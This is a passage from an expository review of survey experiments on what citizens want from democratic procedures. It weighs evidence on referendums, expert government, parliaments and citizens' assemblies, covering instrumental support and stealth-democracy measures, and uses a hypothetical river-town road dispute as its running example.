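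Bengtsson then used cluster analysis to look for groups of people who gave similar answers to all nine questions. The three groups it found fitted the data poorly. People in the same group did not give very similar answers, and the groups were not well separated.

The easiest group to interpret was the 170 people who strongly supported elected representatives and disliked leaving decisions to experts. Another 256 people wanted citizens to be more involved and were very keen on referendums. Yet they also agreed more than either other group that the country would run better under independent experts, which suggests that many of them mainly wanted to take power away from politicians. Even they leaned slightly towards representatives when the alternative was ordinary people, with an average of 0.59. Bengtsson called the remaining 231 people supporters of "technocratic government", but they rated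 elected politicians above experts and differed from the other groups mainly in doubting that citizens should have a larger role.

The questions form neat groups even though the people don't. Musical taste is similar. People who like one opera tend to like others, and the same is true of punk bands, but the population doesn't divide into opera fans and punk fans because many people like some of each. The Finnish respondents seem to have had real leanings for or against experts, representatives and citizen involvement, but few held one of a small number of standard combinations. This does not prove that their views were unsettled, because people with firm but idiosyncratic views would also be hard to sort into groups.

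The clusters covered only 657 of the 806 respondents, presumably because the others left at least one question unanswered. Many of them may well have had no opinion, in which case the public as a whole is even harder to sort into clusters.

Views seem more settled on referendums than on some other procedures. The groups accounted for 29 percent of the variation in answers about referendums, but only 6 percent for making participation easier and 4 percent for letting experts decide. Bengtsson thinks this is because Finns had heard arguments about referendums and elected politicians, and could take sides, but had heard much less about expert decision-making or organised discussions. She concludes that answers about process are not random, but that nobody should treat the answer to a single question as a stable attitude.

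### Whether people simply want a mixture

A person who approves of every option may want a combination of them. A resident of the river town could want engineers to study the traffic, the public to comment and the council to vote, and would then rate all three highly without contradiction. Bengtsson's data offer some support for this, since wanting citizens to be more involved had almost no relationship with choosing ordinary people over representatives. She takes this to mean that people want citizens to have a larger role without replacing their representatives.

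Vittori, Rojon and Pilet (2024), in *Beyond parliamentarism*, argue more generally that researchers have usually treated parliaments, referendums and expert government as alternatives, while real countries combine them. Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union was not legally binding, and Parliament then acted on the result. In the Netherlands, voters rejected an agreement with Ukraine that their parliament had already ratified. If people want arrangements like these, a survey that treats the parts as alternatives will make a coherent preference look inconsistent.

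In August 2021 Vittori and colleagues tested this on 5,008 Italians. Each respondent read two short descriptions of a future decision, one to introduce a new inheritance tax and one to legalise soft drugs. The decision maker varied at random between parliament, citizens in a binding referendum, and a technocratic government, made up of experts instead of elected politicians. It acted alone or after consulting one or both of the others, which made twelve versions, and a little over 400 people read each version on each issue. Respondents rated how acceptable each way of deciding was, from 1 to 7.

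Consulting somebody mostly did not raise the ratings, as it should have if people like mixed procedures in general. Respondents liked a referendum with no consultation at least as much as one that followed advice from parliament or experts. Consulting citizens before parliament decided made no clear difference. Technocratic governments were no more popular than parliament when they decided alone, and consultation raised their ratings only on the inheritance tax, among people who wanted such taxes.

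Expert advice followed by a decision in parliament was the combination that did help. People who opposed the policy found this process more acceptable than a decision by parliament alone. This fits the Finnish results, since it gives experts a role but leaves the decision to elected representatives. However, people's ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the policy than on anything about the process.

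The experiment may have understated the appeal of consultation. Respondents were not told that a decision maker acting alone had refused advice, so they could assume it had taken some. The advisers also always supported the final decision, and Vittori and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement might have changed people's reactions. Disagreement matters a great deal to whether a preference for a mixture is settled, because a resident who wants both an engineers' study and a referendum has not yet decided what should happen if the engineers recommend against the road and the voters want it.

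Liking several procedures at once is not evidence of confusion, but the Italian results give little reason to think that most people have worked out how to combine them. The results suggest that people favour one fairly modest arrangement, in which experts advise and parliament decides, and that they also like referendums, whether or not anyone is consulted.

### Making people give something up

Researchers have also tried to measure how much people value democratic procedures by making them give up something else they want. They often use a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, and compare many choices to see how much each feature matters.

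Mortenson and Nisbet (2025), in *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*, surveyed 623 Americans in August 2024. Respondents saw two imaginary countries at a time and picked the one closer to their ideal democracy, repeating the task five times. The countries differed in political equality, the rule of law, freedom of expression and economic well-being. Each of these could treat everybody well, favour people like the respondent, or disadvantage them. For example, the courts might treat everyone equally or favour the respondent's own group.

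On average, respondents preferred the version that treated everybody well, even to the one that favoured their own group. But Mortenson and Nisbet argue that people's commitment to democratic principles depends on their economic situation. Respondents chose a country where everyone was prosperous more than half the time, whatever its courts were like. They chose one where people like them were poor less than 55 percent of the time, even if its courts were fair.

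Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Poverty makes a country less attractive whatever its courts are like, so all of the figures would fall even if respondents cared about fair courts as much as before. If poverty weakened their commitment, the gap between the figures for fair and unfair courts would shrink. Statistical tests found that the effects of the democratic principles varied with economic conditions. But Mortenson and Nisbet admit that their analysis can't establish whether the economy changes how much people value fair courts or fair courts change how much people value the economy.

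After making their choices, respondents ranked nine features of democracy by how essential they were. The rankings were a poor guide to those choices, worse than age and education. Northwestern University's *Pocketbook realities reshape Americans’ commitment to democratic ideals*, a summary of the study, makes the stronger claim that people who professed strong support for democracy were often willing to abandon its principles. A ranking can't show that, because it records only which parts of democracy a person puts first, and someone who ranks elections above free speech may be strongly committed to both. Still, if people's stated priorities predict their choices so poorly, that is a problem for surveys.

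One exception was the quarter of respondents who gave the highest priority to civil liberties. They preferred a country that met everyone's needs to one where people like them were wealthy. At least for this group, what people ranked first had some connection with what they would give up.

*The democratic ideal under stress*, by Rauh, Giebler and colleagues (2026), reports two larger experiments, with 9,000 people in Germany, Hungary, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Spain. They took place in November 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one, respondents imagined a future disease that would kill about one person in a hundred if the government did nothing, and chose between packages of measures against it, each with eleven features.

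A ban on leaving home without a special reason made people 8.5 percentage points less likely to choose a package, and closing non-essential shops made them 7.9 points less likely. Postponing elections, banning political rallies and fining news media for false information had almost no effect on average. Rauh and colleagues had predicted that people would defend these democratic rights, and they report that the prediction failed.

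The result is less alarming than it first appears. Respondents read that the measures would initially last two months, and someone can accept a short delay to an election in an epidemic without being indifferent to elections. Some people may also regard fines for false information as a protection for democracy. An average near zero can also hide disagreement. Postponing elections made a package 7.1 points less popular in Hungary but slightly more popular in Poland and Japan. A similar experiment in the United States and Britain early in the pandemic had found more resistance to postponing elections and banning protests.

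The other experiment bears more directly on procedures. Respondents saw seven ways of making decisions, four at a time, and picked the most and least important of each four. Consulting experts came first by a wide margin. Consulting businesses, seeking citizens' views and acting quickly came next, roughly level. Agreement between parties came second to last, and a vote in parliament came last. Respondents picked a parliamentary vote as least important 32 percentage points more often than as most important.

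This order was much the same whether the question mentioned the pandemic, climate change or no particular problem, although citizens' views counted for more when it named no problem. It was also broadly similar across the six countries, except that Germans placed parliamentary votes nearer the middle. The answers were therefore not random, but this consistency does not show that each person had a settled ranking beforehand. The questionnaire described expert input as a way to reach "evidence-based decisions", and many people could have reacted to that phrase the same way on the spot.

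When Finns had to choose, they put elected representatives well ahead of experts. Ten years later, people in six other countries put experts first and parliament last. Besides the pandemic and the difference in countries, the questions were different. The Finns chose who should make decisions, while the later respondents judged what was most important when making them. Someone could want parliament to decide and still think that good evidence matters more than the vote itself, especially if they take the vote for granted.

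How people rank the options depends on what role each would play, and many people may not have thought about roles until they read the question. Forcing people to choose is often a good way to get past their habit of approving of everything, but these results suggest that it doesn't reveal a single ranking they already held.

### What people mean when they support democracy

People also support very different systems of government when they don't have to choose between them. *Searching for the Democratic Disconnect* (De Simone, Martini and colleagues, 2026) combined about 55,000 interviews from eight European countries between 1996 and 2022. On average, 91.9 percent of people thought a democratic political system was good, but more than one in five also approved of having a strong leader who does not bother with parliament and elections. In Italy, the share approving of such a leader had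 risen to 33.2 percent by the most recent survey.

On average, 92 percent approve of democracy and more than 20 percent approve of the strong leader, so at least 12 percent must approve of both. De Simone and colleagues call such attitudes ambivalent, and suggest that people may attach different meanings to the word "democracy" or may just give the answer they think is expected.

Because the word "democracy" is vague, De Simone and colleagues also used a January 2025 survey of about 15,000 people in the same countries, excluding those who had rushed through it. It asked about specific principles, such as whether a government may limit the independence of judges, restrict the media or get around constitutional checks. People with more education tended to support these principles more. Women supported them somewhat less than men did, although they were just as likely to support democracy in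 general terms. The general question alone would not have revealed this difference, which is hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that some women may doubt that courts and similar institutions are neutral, which would not make them less democratic.

For *Lip service to liberal democracy in Western Europe?*, Kaftan (2024) surveyed 14,000 people in Britain, France, Germany and Italy in early 2020, asking them to say in their own words what democracy meant to them. She then used a program to group words that tended to occur together into topics. Most of the topics concerned elections, everybody having a say, and freedoms such as free speech. British respondents wrote more about having a say, while those in the other three countries wrote more about civil liberties.

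Few people mentioned the separation of powers, the protection of minorities or the rule of law. The closest topic was equal rights and opportunities, which made up between 8.6 and 9.9 percent of the answers in each country. As Kaftan points out, people who leave something out may still support it when asked about it. Her results therefore show only that most Europeans don't have independent courts in mind when they endorse democracy, not that they oppose them. Most of what they do have in mind fits a basic idea of free elections, but it would not settle many questions about procedure. For example, two neighbours who both want everyone to have a say could still disagree about whether that means holding a referendum on a new road or electing a council to decide.

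Tests have given little support to the other explanation, that people claim to support democracy because they think they should. Kaftan used a list experiment, which measures how many people hold an unpopular opinion without identifying them. One group reported how many of three statements they agreed with. Another group did the same with a list that added a fourth statement, that it would be better if their country were not a democracy. The difference between the groups' average counts gives the share who agree with the fourth statement. If people were hiding their views, this share should have been clearly higher than the share who agreed when asked openly. In Italy, it was 20.8 percent, compared with 19.5 percent when people were asked openly. The differences in the other countries were also small, and none was statistically significant.

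Magalhães and Aarslew (2025), in *Survey measures of democratic attitudes and social desirability bias*, reached the same conclusion in other ways. People usually give less socially approved answers when no interviewer is present. During the pandemic, six of 24 countries in the European Social Survey switched from interviews to questionnaires that people completed alone. Support for democracy did not clearly fall in those six compared with the rest. The one possible exception was support for minority rights, where people may have been hiding their views about minorities more than their views about democracy.

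Magalhães and Aarslew also compared interviews and questionnaires that had run at the same time in Britain and Finland. In Britain, people who answered alone rated every democratic principle slightly lower, as they might if an interviewer's presence made people hide undemocratic views. But in both countries, people who answered alone were also less willing to accept a strong leader who is above the law, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people were hiding such views from interviewers. Magalhães and Aarslew think it more likely that people are readier to agree, or to give positive ratings generally, when talking to someone. They also ran their own list experiment in Portugal on whether governments should be able to ignore court rulings they regard as biased. They found no sign of hidden support, but the experiment had only 379 participants, so it could have missed a modest amount.

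So most people who say they support democracy probably mean it, and the near-unanimous agreement needs another explanation. Magalhães and Aarslew suggest that an abstract word like "democracy" brings idealised thoughts to mind. Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict this, since it holds that people answer from whichever considerations they have in mind at the time. A resident may think about fairness and having a say when asked whether the town should be run democratically, but about the bill when asked whether only taxpayers should vote on the road. Both answers would be sincere, even if the resident had never considered how they fit together.

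## The view that people back whichever procedure they expect to win under

A resident may say that everyone should vote on important matters, then say that the council should decide about a proposed river road. The resident may have no settled view of procedure. Or they may be firmly against the road, suspect that most of the town wants it, and choose the procedure most likely to stop it.

People who back a procedure because they expect to win under it support it instrumentally, for the result, rather than intrinsically, because they think the procedure itself is right. Instrumental support need not be selfish. Werner uses the term for backing a procedure to get any policy a person wants, so it covers a rich person who backs a referendum on higher taxes for the rich because they favour those taxes.

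Political theorists have long hoped that people who can't agree on policy can still agree on rules. Harms and Landwehr (2017), in *Preferences for direct democracy*, point out that this hope rests partly on the assumption that nobody can tell whom the rules will favour. Once people can tell, as when a government redraws electoral districts, they end up arguing about results instead of rules.

A survey that asks whether a country should hold more referendums also gives people little basis for guessing who would win, because it doesn't say what the referendums would be about. They can guess if the survey names a particular issue. In *Be careful what you wish for*, Harms and Landwehr (2019) give the example of David Cameron, the British prime minister who called the 2016 vote on leaving the European Union, wrongly confident that voters would decide his way. They suspect that politicians, who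 have to think strategically, choose procedures for their expected results even more than citizens do.

### Ten possible referendums

In July 2017 Werner asked 1,289 Dutch adults about binding referendums on ten proposals, all of which would change existing policy. Six were national, including higher taxes on high incomes, admitting more migrants, and allowing abortion after the third month. Four were local, such as banning cars from the town centre and reserving more houses for social housing.

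Werner first asked what people thought of referendums in general, then whether they wanted one on each proposal, then whether they supported the proposals, and finally whether most people in the Netherlands shared their opinion. Asking about the majority first would have made people think about winning before they said whether they wanted a referendum. The order she used may still have affected the answers, since someone who has just asked for a referendum may be readier to say that most people agree with them.

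Sixty percent favoured national referendums in general, and 65 percent favoured local ones. Support for referendums on the specific proposals was lower and varied a good deal. Werner found that 832 people supported a referendum on at least one proposal and opposed a referendum on at least one other. Another 257 were in favour or neutral every time, and 200 were against or neutral every time.

About 65 percent of these people changed their answer about whether a referendum should decide from one proposal to another. That doesn't show that they were trying to win, because someone who picked a point on Werner's seven-point scale at random for each proposal would also count as a switcher more than 99 percent of the time. The people Converse described as having nonattitudes would therefore look the same as people with a strategy. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the switches match the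 outcomes people want.

Werner checked this by comparing different people and by comparing each person's answers across proposals. Comparing different people is risky, because those who like a proposal may also differ in education, trust in politicians or readiness to agree with survey questions. Comparing each person's own answers avoids this by testing whether people are more supportive of a referendum on the proposals they like more. A habit of agreeing with everything raises all of a person's answers, so it largely cancels out.

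Both comparisons gave the same result. People were more supportive of a referendum when they wanted the policy, and more supportive when they thought most people shared their opinion. The two effects also seemed to work independently, which may look odd. Surely the prospect of winning should matter more to someone who wants the change? Suppose, though, that the river town will not build its road unless a referendum approves it. A resident who thinks only about the result would see the vote like this:

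| Resident's view | Expects most of the town to agree | Expects to be outvoted |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the road | Gains the road | Nothing changes |
| Wants to keep the riverbank | Nothing changes | Loses the riverbank |

Expecting to be in the majority makes the vote more attractive in both rows, because it gives supporters a chance of getting the road and removes opponents' fear of losing the riverbank. Wanting the road also makes the vote more attractive in both columns. The two effects should add together, as they did in Werner's data, although she ran that check after her main analysis and treats it cautiously.

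Werner's full statistical model, which included personal characteristics such as age and political trust, explained 25 percent of the variation in support for the specific referendums. Without the two instrumental motives, it explained 17 percent, a substantial drop for two survey questions. The full model still left three quarters of the variation unexplained, which could partly reflect principle and partly people making up answers.

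When Werner analysed the proposals one at a time, some didn't fit the overall pattern. Expecting a majority made no clear difference to support for a referendum on social housing, and the result for taxes was borderline. Wanting the policy made no clear difference for the ban on cars. On immigration the pattern was reversed, with people who wanted to admit more migrants less keen on a referendum.

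Werner's explanation is that opponents of migration tended to like referendums in general. Another is possible, because the table is based on the assumption that nothing changes without a vote. Opponents may have believed that the government would admit more migrants anyway, in which case a referendum gave them a chance to stop it. That would be consistent with the instrumental explanation, but the explanation could then account for both supporters and opponents wanting a vote. To test it, researchers need to ask people what they think will happen without one.

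A bigger limitation is that Werner surveyed people only once, so her data can't rule out that wanting a referendum makes people believe they are in the majority. She thinks this is less plausible than the reverse.

### Expecting a majority that isn't there

In 2016, Harms and Landwehr asked about 2,900 members of a German survey panel how the country should decide one randomly assigned issue: assisted suicide, immigration, renewable energy or taxation. Respondents could choose a referendum, a decision by parliament, a recommendation from independent experts that the government would carry out, or a solution worked out by representatives of all the affected groups. They then gave their own opinion on the issue and said what they thought most Germans believed.

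People who expected a clear majority on their side were about 24 percentage points more likely to choose a referendum than people who expected a clear majority against them. Expecting a majority did not make people more likely to choose parliament or the affected groups, and it made no clear difference for experts. This fits the instrumental explanation, since people can predict the result of a referendum from public opinion more easily than the result of the other procedures.

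However, very few people expected to lose. Only 1 to 6 percent of each of the four groups thought that a clear majority was against them, or fewer than a hundred people in the whole study. When Harms and Landwehr looked at expected winners and losers separately, expecting to lose had no clear effect overall, but with so few people they could easily have missed one. Werner found that people who didn't know what the majority thought were no keener on a referendum than people who expected to be outvoted, so expecting to win may raise support without expecting to lose lowering it.

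The results also depended on the issue. Expecting to win made people more likely to choose a referendum on assisted suicide or immigration, but not on taxation or energy. Immigration was the only issue on which expecting to lose made people less likely to choose a referendum.

That confidence is often misplaced. Many people overestimate how many others share their views, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In the immigration group, about 9 percent of respondents thought that a clear majority shared their opinion. Roughly three quarters of them opposed admitting refugees and were wrong about the majority, judging by the other respondents' opinions. These mistaken opponents were much more likely than others to choose a referendum. The few people who supported admitting refugees and thought a clear majority agreed with them were, if anything, less likely than others to choose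 a referendum, which is hard to explain if people back whatever procedure they expect to win under.

False consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's views, complicates the proposal that people who disagree should settle on a fair procedure. If two neighbours disagree about a road and each believes that most of the town is on their side, both will agree to a referendum. A survey would record this as agreement about procedure, but their agreement depends on two predictions that can't both be right, and one reliable opinion poll could end it.

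### Telling people what others think

People's beliefs about the majority may be wishful thinking, so a better test is to change those beliefs and see what happens. Pilet, Bol and colleagues did this in *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (2023), which surveyed 14,043 people in 15 Western European countries. They asked about citizens' assemblies, in which citizens chosen by lot learn about an issue, discuss it and usually make recommendations. In this survey, the assembly would make the decision instead of politicians. Overall support was lukewarm, at 4.32 on a scale from 0 to 10.

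An assembly chosen by lot should roughly reflect the public, so people who know that most others agree with them can expect it to take their side. Pilet and colleagues first asked respondents whether they agreed that their country had benefited from the European Union, that social benefits made society more equal, and that immigrants helped the economy. They then gave a random half of the respondents real survey figures showing what share of the country agreed with each statement. Finally, they asked everybody whether such an assembly should decide on each issue.

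Among people who received no figures on public opinion, support for an assembly on Europe or immigration was unrelated to how many others shared their view. Among those who received figures, support rose very slightly with the size of their own side. The researchers estimated that a person who learned that 60 percent of the country agreed with them would rate an assembly on Europe about 0.1 points higher, and one on immigration about 0.2 points higher, than a person who learned that 40 percent did. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level once the researchers took people's backgrounds into account.

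On social benefits, the information had the opposite effect. People on the larger side were already much keener on an assembly before they were told the figures, and the figures weakened that link. Pilet and colleagues think that people could already guess where the majority stood on this issue. Even if they could, that does not explain why confirming the guess would weaken the link. Perhaps people had overestimated their majority and the figures corrected them. Or people who approve of social benefits may like the idea of ordinary citizens deciding about them for reasons unrelated to winning.

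Pilet and colleagues conclude that support for assemblies depends partly on expecting a favourable result. Their evidence is weaker than Werner's evidence on referendums, but their test was also a hard one for the theory to pass. The three statements were about whether something had been beneficial, and none was a policy that an assembly could adopt. Someone who learns that most people think immigrants help the economy still has to guess what an assembly would do about immigration. Its members might also change their minds during discussion, so majority opinion predicts an assembly's result less well than a referendum's.

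### Groups that could expect to be outvoted

Some people have good reason to expect to lose on many issues. In 1950 Belgium held a consultation on whether its king should return, and the Dutch-speaking majority outvoted the French-speaking minority. Belgium has held no national referendum since. If people choose procedures by their likely results, French-speaking Belgians should be wary of referendums and prefer citizens' assemblies, which aim for consensus and try to include every group.

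Niessen, Mueller and Reuchamps (2025), in *Do I want it if we'll lose it?*, tested this view in Belgium, Canada and Switzerland, where French-speakers are a minority. In late 2020 they asked people from the two largest language groups in each country whether elected politicians, citizens chosen by lot, or referendums should decide important matters. They also asked how much influence French-speakers had in national politics.

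The predictions mostly failed. French-speakers who thought their group had little influence were more supportive of citizens' assemblies, as expected, but also of referendums. In Belgium, French-speakers rated referendums higher on average than Dutch-speakers did. Niessen and colleagues conclude that people who think the current system serves their group want to keep it, while those who think it doesn't will support almost any alternative, including one that might serve the group no better.

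This support is still instrumental, but it doesn't involve much calculation. It resembles Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's explanation of why people who distrust politicians want referendums. Eck and Paulis (2025), in *Defending the Status Quo or Seeking Change?*, similarly argue that voters whose party lost an election should support referendums more, because representative democracy has failed them, while those whose party won want it to govern without constraint.

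Language group also mattered less than its political importance in these countries would suggest. Together, country and language group accounted for only 5.4 percent of the variation in support for referendums and 1.9 percent for citizens' assemblies. Individual characteristics, such as satisfaction with democracy and financial comfort, mattered at least as much. But Niessen and colleagues asked about important decisions in general, not about a specific issue that divided the two language groups. They suspect that being outvoted was too hypothetical to worry people, and that the expected pattern might appear if a country used referendums regularly and the groups fought over them.

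### People who want referendums anyway

Support for a referendum reflects people's general opinion of referendums as well as instrumental motives. When Werner added that general opinion to her analysis, it helped to predict whether people wanted a referendum on a specific proposal, while the effects of wanting the policy and expecting a majority barely changed.

Harms and Landwehr found the same in Germany. Their measure of people's general attitude to referendums came from a survey the year before, so the issue people were later assigned could not have influenced it. People who had fully agreed that Germany should hold more referendums were about 48 percentage points more likely to choose one for their issue than people who had fully disagreed. That gap is twice the one between people who expected to win and people who expected to lose.

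Some of this may not be intrinsic. Harms and Landwehr point out that someone might like referendums in general because they believe most people share their opinions on most issues. Werner's data support this suspicion, since people who thought others generally agreed with them were also more supportive of referendums in general. In the river town, a resident who always seems to be in the majority can support every referendum without having to choose between principle and winning.

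Werner and Jacobs (2021), in *Are Populists Sore Losers?*, looked for intrinsic support for referendums among people with populist attitudes, the group in which they least expected to find it. Populists see politics as a struggle between a good people and a corrupt elite. They like referendums more than other people do, and the researchers predicted that this was mainly because a referendum lets them bypass politicians and get their way.

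Werner and Jacobs tested the prediction on the 2018 Dutch referendum on the powers of the intelligence services, surveying 666 people before and after the vote. As predicted, populists were more supportive of holding the referendum. But their support depended less on their opinion of the law than other people's did, and expecting to win mattered no more to them than to anyone else. Populists on the losing side were also more willing than other losers to accept the result. Werner and Jacobs conclude that populists' support was more principled than they had expected.

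The law was convenient for the study because there were populists on both sides. For the same reason, it may not have tested populists' principles. Werner and Jacobs acknowledge that immigration would be a harder test.

In experiments in Austria and Germany, Fölsch, Dolezal and colleagues (2024, *Cue-taking, populist attitudes, and support for holding a referendum*) randomly varied the policy a referendum would be about and whether political parties, independent experts and the public wanted to hold it. Support for holding the referendum depended mainly on whether people liked the policy and on what their preferred party wanted, with no systematic difference between populists and others. Fölsch and colleagues take this as evidence that populists, too, support referendums as a means of getting policies they want.

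Their experiments provide better evidence about causes because the researchers controlled what people read, while Werner and Jacobs have the advantage of studying a real decision. For now, it seems safest to say that some people support referendums on principle, but that populist attitudes do not reliably identify them.

### Telling a reasoned view from a self-serving one

Wanting different procedures for different issues can be sensible. A resident might want the town to vote on whether to build a road but want engineers to design its drains. Werner cites a Spanish study by Magdalena Wojcieszak in which support for letting citizens decide was highest for abortion, lower for migration and lowest for taxation. People may have thought that anyone can form a view on abortion, while taxation takes expertise.

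The German experiment supports this interpretation. Because Harms and Landwehr assigned the issues at random, any difference between the groups should come from the issue itself. Respondents were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose a referendum for assisted suicide than for renewable energy, and 9 points more likely for immigration. Taxation was no different from energy. The gaps remained after the researchers controlled for whether respondents expected to win. The researchers had predicted this pattern because they considered energy and taxation more complicated.

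If the procedure people prefer depended only on the issue, supporters and opponents of the same proposal would want the same procedure. On most of Werner's proposals they didn't, so the issue can't be the whole explanation. But even a difference between the two sides doesn't prove that people are self-serving. Someone who believes that refugees have a right to protection may want the country to admit them and also think that no majority should be able to refuse. Both opinions follow from the same principle, and neither depends on a guess about who would win.

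Asking about the same issue in both directions would help test this view. Someone who thinks taxes are too complicated for a referendum should oppose holding one whether it proposes raising or cutting them, while someone who only wants lower taxes should oppose a referendum on raising them and support one on cutting them. Werner asked about changes in only one direction, and acknowledges that opposite proposals might have given different results.

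The most direct test would vary only people's chances of winning, keeping the issue and their opinions the same. Researchers could tell some residents that a clear majority of the town agrees with them about the road, and tell others, truthfully, about a town where a clear majority would be against them. If the residents who expect to lose want a referendum as much as those who expect to win, their support does not depend on winning. The majority must be clear in both cases because some people may think a referendum is right whenever the public has made up its mind, whichever side it is on. Harms and Landwehr call this attitude majoritarianism. They found some evidence of it, but the evidence disappeared when they controlled for age, education and similar characteristics. Pilet and colleagues came closest to this test, and found that the chance of winning made only a small difference to support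 for assemblies.

Researchers can also measure what kinds of process people will accept to get the result they want. Schwaiger's *What Do Citizens Accept?* describes an experiment with about 2,500 people in Germany and the United States that varies the procedure and the policy outcome separately. Some decisions come from an assertive leader acting alone, and others from a more inclusive process or one with constitutional limits. This design can show whether people prefer an inclusive process even when it produces a policy they dislike, and how much a policy they like makes up for a bad process.

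## The view that people hold considered views and want more say

People give up nothing when they choose between procedures in a survey experiment. Neblo and colleagues also gave people a chance to act. They suspected that many Americans would like to be involved in politics but stay away because it looks rigged and nobody seems to want their opinion.

People's present behaviour fits this account as well as it fits Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's. A resident of the river town who skips council meetings may find roads boring, or may assume that the councillors have already made up their minds. The legal scholar Richard Posner argued that if a day spent discussing the issues were worthwhile, nobody would have to pay voters to do it. But in an earlier survey that Neblo and colleagues cite, 85 percent of people who had not attended a meeting about public issues said that nobody had ever invited them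 to one.

### Whether people would join in if politics were cleaner

The two accounts predict opposite effects of cleaning up politics. People who get involved only to restrain crooks should lose interest, while those put off by crooks should become more interested.

In September 2008 Neblo and colleagues asked 404 Americans whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved if politics were less influenced by "self-serving officials and powerful special interests". They also asked the same people how they would feel if politics were more influenced by them. Sixty-two percent were more interested in the cleaner politics, 8 percent were less interested in it, and 30 percent gave the same answer to both questions. The split was even more lopsided on a second pair of questions, about sessions where citizens discuss issues with members of Congress. More than eleven people were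 keener to take part if politics were cleaner for every one who was less keen.

Random answers can't explain this. Each question had four possible answers, so people who chose at random would have given the same answer twice 25 percent of the time, and their two answers would have differed in each direction 37.5 percent of the time.

The format may have exaggerated the difference, though. Respondents saw both questions on the same screen, always in the same order, which made the contrast between clean and dirty politics hard to miss. Someone who never exercises might say that a cleaner gym would interest them more than a dirtier one, and still never go. Respondents whose interest would stay the same couldn't say so, and had to answer "more" or "less" to both questions. The respondents also belonged to a standing survey panel, and Neblo and colleagues accept that people who stay on such a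 panel may be unusually willing to take part in things.

The answers are still a problem for Hibbing and Theiss-Morse. If most people wanted to leave politics to honest officials, more than 8 percent should have said so, even if some were embarrassed to sound uncivic. But the answers are much weaker evidence that the 62 percent would take part in anything.

### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

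In a separate 2006 survey, Neblo and colleagues paired each of the four stealth items with a new statement expressing an opposing view, which they called a sunshine item. They also let people answer "neither agree nor disagree", an option the 1998 survey did not include. The table shows how many people agreed with each statement.

| Stealth item | Agreed | Sunshine item | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
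| Politicians should stop talking and act | 66% | Politicians should debate thoroughly before major changes | 92% |
| Compromise is selling out | 43% | A diverse country needs openness and compromise | 83% |
| Leave decisions to successful business people | 18% | Running a government differs in important ways from running a business | 73% |
| Leave decisions to unelected experts | 13% | The people and their representatives should have the final say | 80% |

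If each pair of items measured two ends of one opinion, people who scored high on the stealth items would have scored low on the sunshine items, and the correlation between the two scores would have been close to −1. It was −0.07, which is almost no relationship. Since 66 percent of people agreed that politicians should stop talking and 92 percent agreed that they should debate thoroughly, at least 58 percent must have agreed with both.

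Acquiescence is an obvious possible explanation, because people who agree with everything endorse both sides, which could hide a real opposition between them. But the correlation moved only to −0.12 when Neblo and colleagues adjusted for acquiescence, and only 4 percent of respondents agreed with all eight statements. Acquiescence may still have raised the original support for experts and business people. With a neutral option available, 13 percent wanted to leave decisions to experts, compared with 31 percent in 1998.

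Neblo and colleagues think people answered the sunshine items according to how they believe representative democracy should work, and the stealth items according to what they would settle for, given the politicians they have. For example, a resident could believe that councils should debate a road thoroughly, but that their own council, after three years of bickering, should stop debating and act. On this reading, people who score high on the stealth items like the present system least. They would prefer more direct democracy, would like stealth democracy better still, and would most like a system where representatives debate honestly and consult the public.

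The other possibility is that the answers have little structure. People may agree with both "debate thoroughly", which sounds wise, and "stop talking", which sounds refreshing, because of whatever each brings to mind. Neblo and colleagues reject the idea that these were nonattitudes, because people answered the sunshine items consistently with one another and both sets of answers helped predict later behaviour. This evidence rules out random answers, but not the ambivalence that Zaller and Feldman described, in which people might respond warmly to four statements in praise of democracy and, a minute later, just as warmly to a complaint about politicians.

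Some of the result probably comes from the statements themselves. The paired statements are not strict opposites. Almost anyone can accept that there are "some important differences" between a government and a business, including someone who would like a business person to run the government. When nine people in ten agree with a statement, there is also little variation to correlate with anything else.

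We can't tell from the near-zero correlation which reading is right, but it does show that agreeing with the stealth items is no sign that a person rejects democratic debate. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse had concluded from their focus groups that most people reject the idea that politicians need to argue because they represent different constituencies. When Neblo and colleagues asked people about that idea directly, 84 percent agreed and 6 percent disagreed. Some may have agreed out of habit, but if most people rejected the idea, more than 6 percent would have disagreed.

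Neblo and colleagues also interviewed a small group about what the statements meant to them. Many who had agreed with leaving decisions to business people were thinking of candidates such as Ross Perot or Michael Bloomberg, who would have to win an election. They disliked the idea of oil executives writing energy policy. The group was not a representative sample, but the interviews show that someone with an ordinary democratic opinion can easily give an answer that looks undemocratic.

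Researchers could ask people how they would want decisions made if politicians were honest, and then how they want them made now. The answers would help to separate people's ideal from their fallback. Neblo and colleagues instead inferred which was which from how people responded to an invitation.

### An invitation from a member of Congress

In a 2006 survey, more than 3,000 people read about a hypothetical session where citizens would discuss public issues, and said how interested they would be in joining. Researchers randomly varied the details. The session could last an hour or a day, take place online or in person, cover immigration or important issues in general, and include a local official, a member of Congress or neither. Some versions offered $25 for taking part.

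Eighty-three percent were at least somewhat interested in attending. The chance to meet a member of Congress raised interest slightly, as did the money, but people were just as interested in giving up a whole day as an hour. Neblo and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may not have pictured what attending would involve, which is a good reason not to take the 83 percent literally.

The other 17 percent explained why they were not interested. Forty-two percent of them said they did not know enough, 31 percent said they were too busy, and 29 percent said they disliked conflict. Only 15 percent said they had no interest in politics, and 4 percent said that everyone already knew what to do. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse emphasize this last reason most in their theory.

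The researchers made the real invitation in the summer and early autumn of 2006, offering random samples of people in 13 congressional districts an online discussion of immigration policy with their own member of Congress. Participants had to complete four surveys, read background material and be free for an hour at a fixed time. Sixty-five percent of those invited agreed in principle. The researchers gave places to a random selection of them, and 34 percent of those selected attended.

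These figures suggest that about 22 in every 100 people would have attended if everyone willing had received a place (0.65 × 0.34). That is a lot for such a demanding request. However, about two-thirds of those who said yes did not come, although some of them must have had other commitments.

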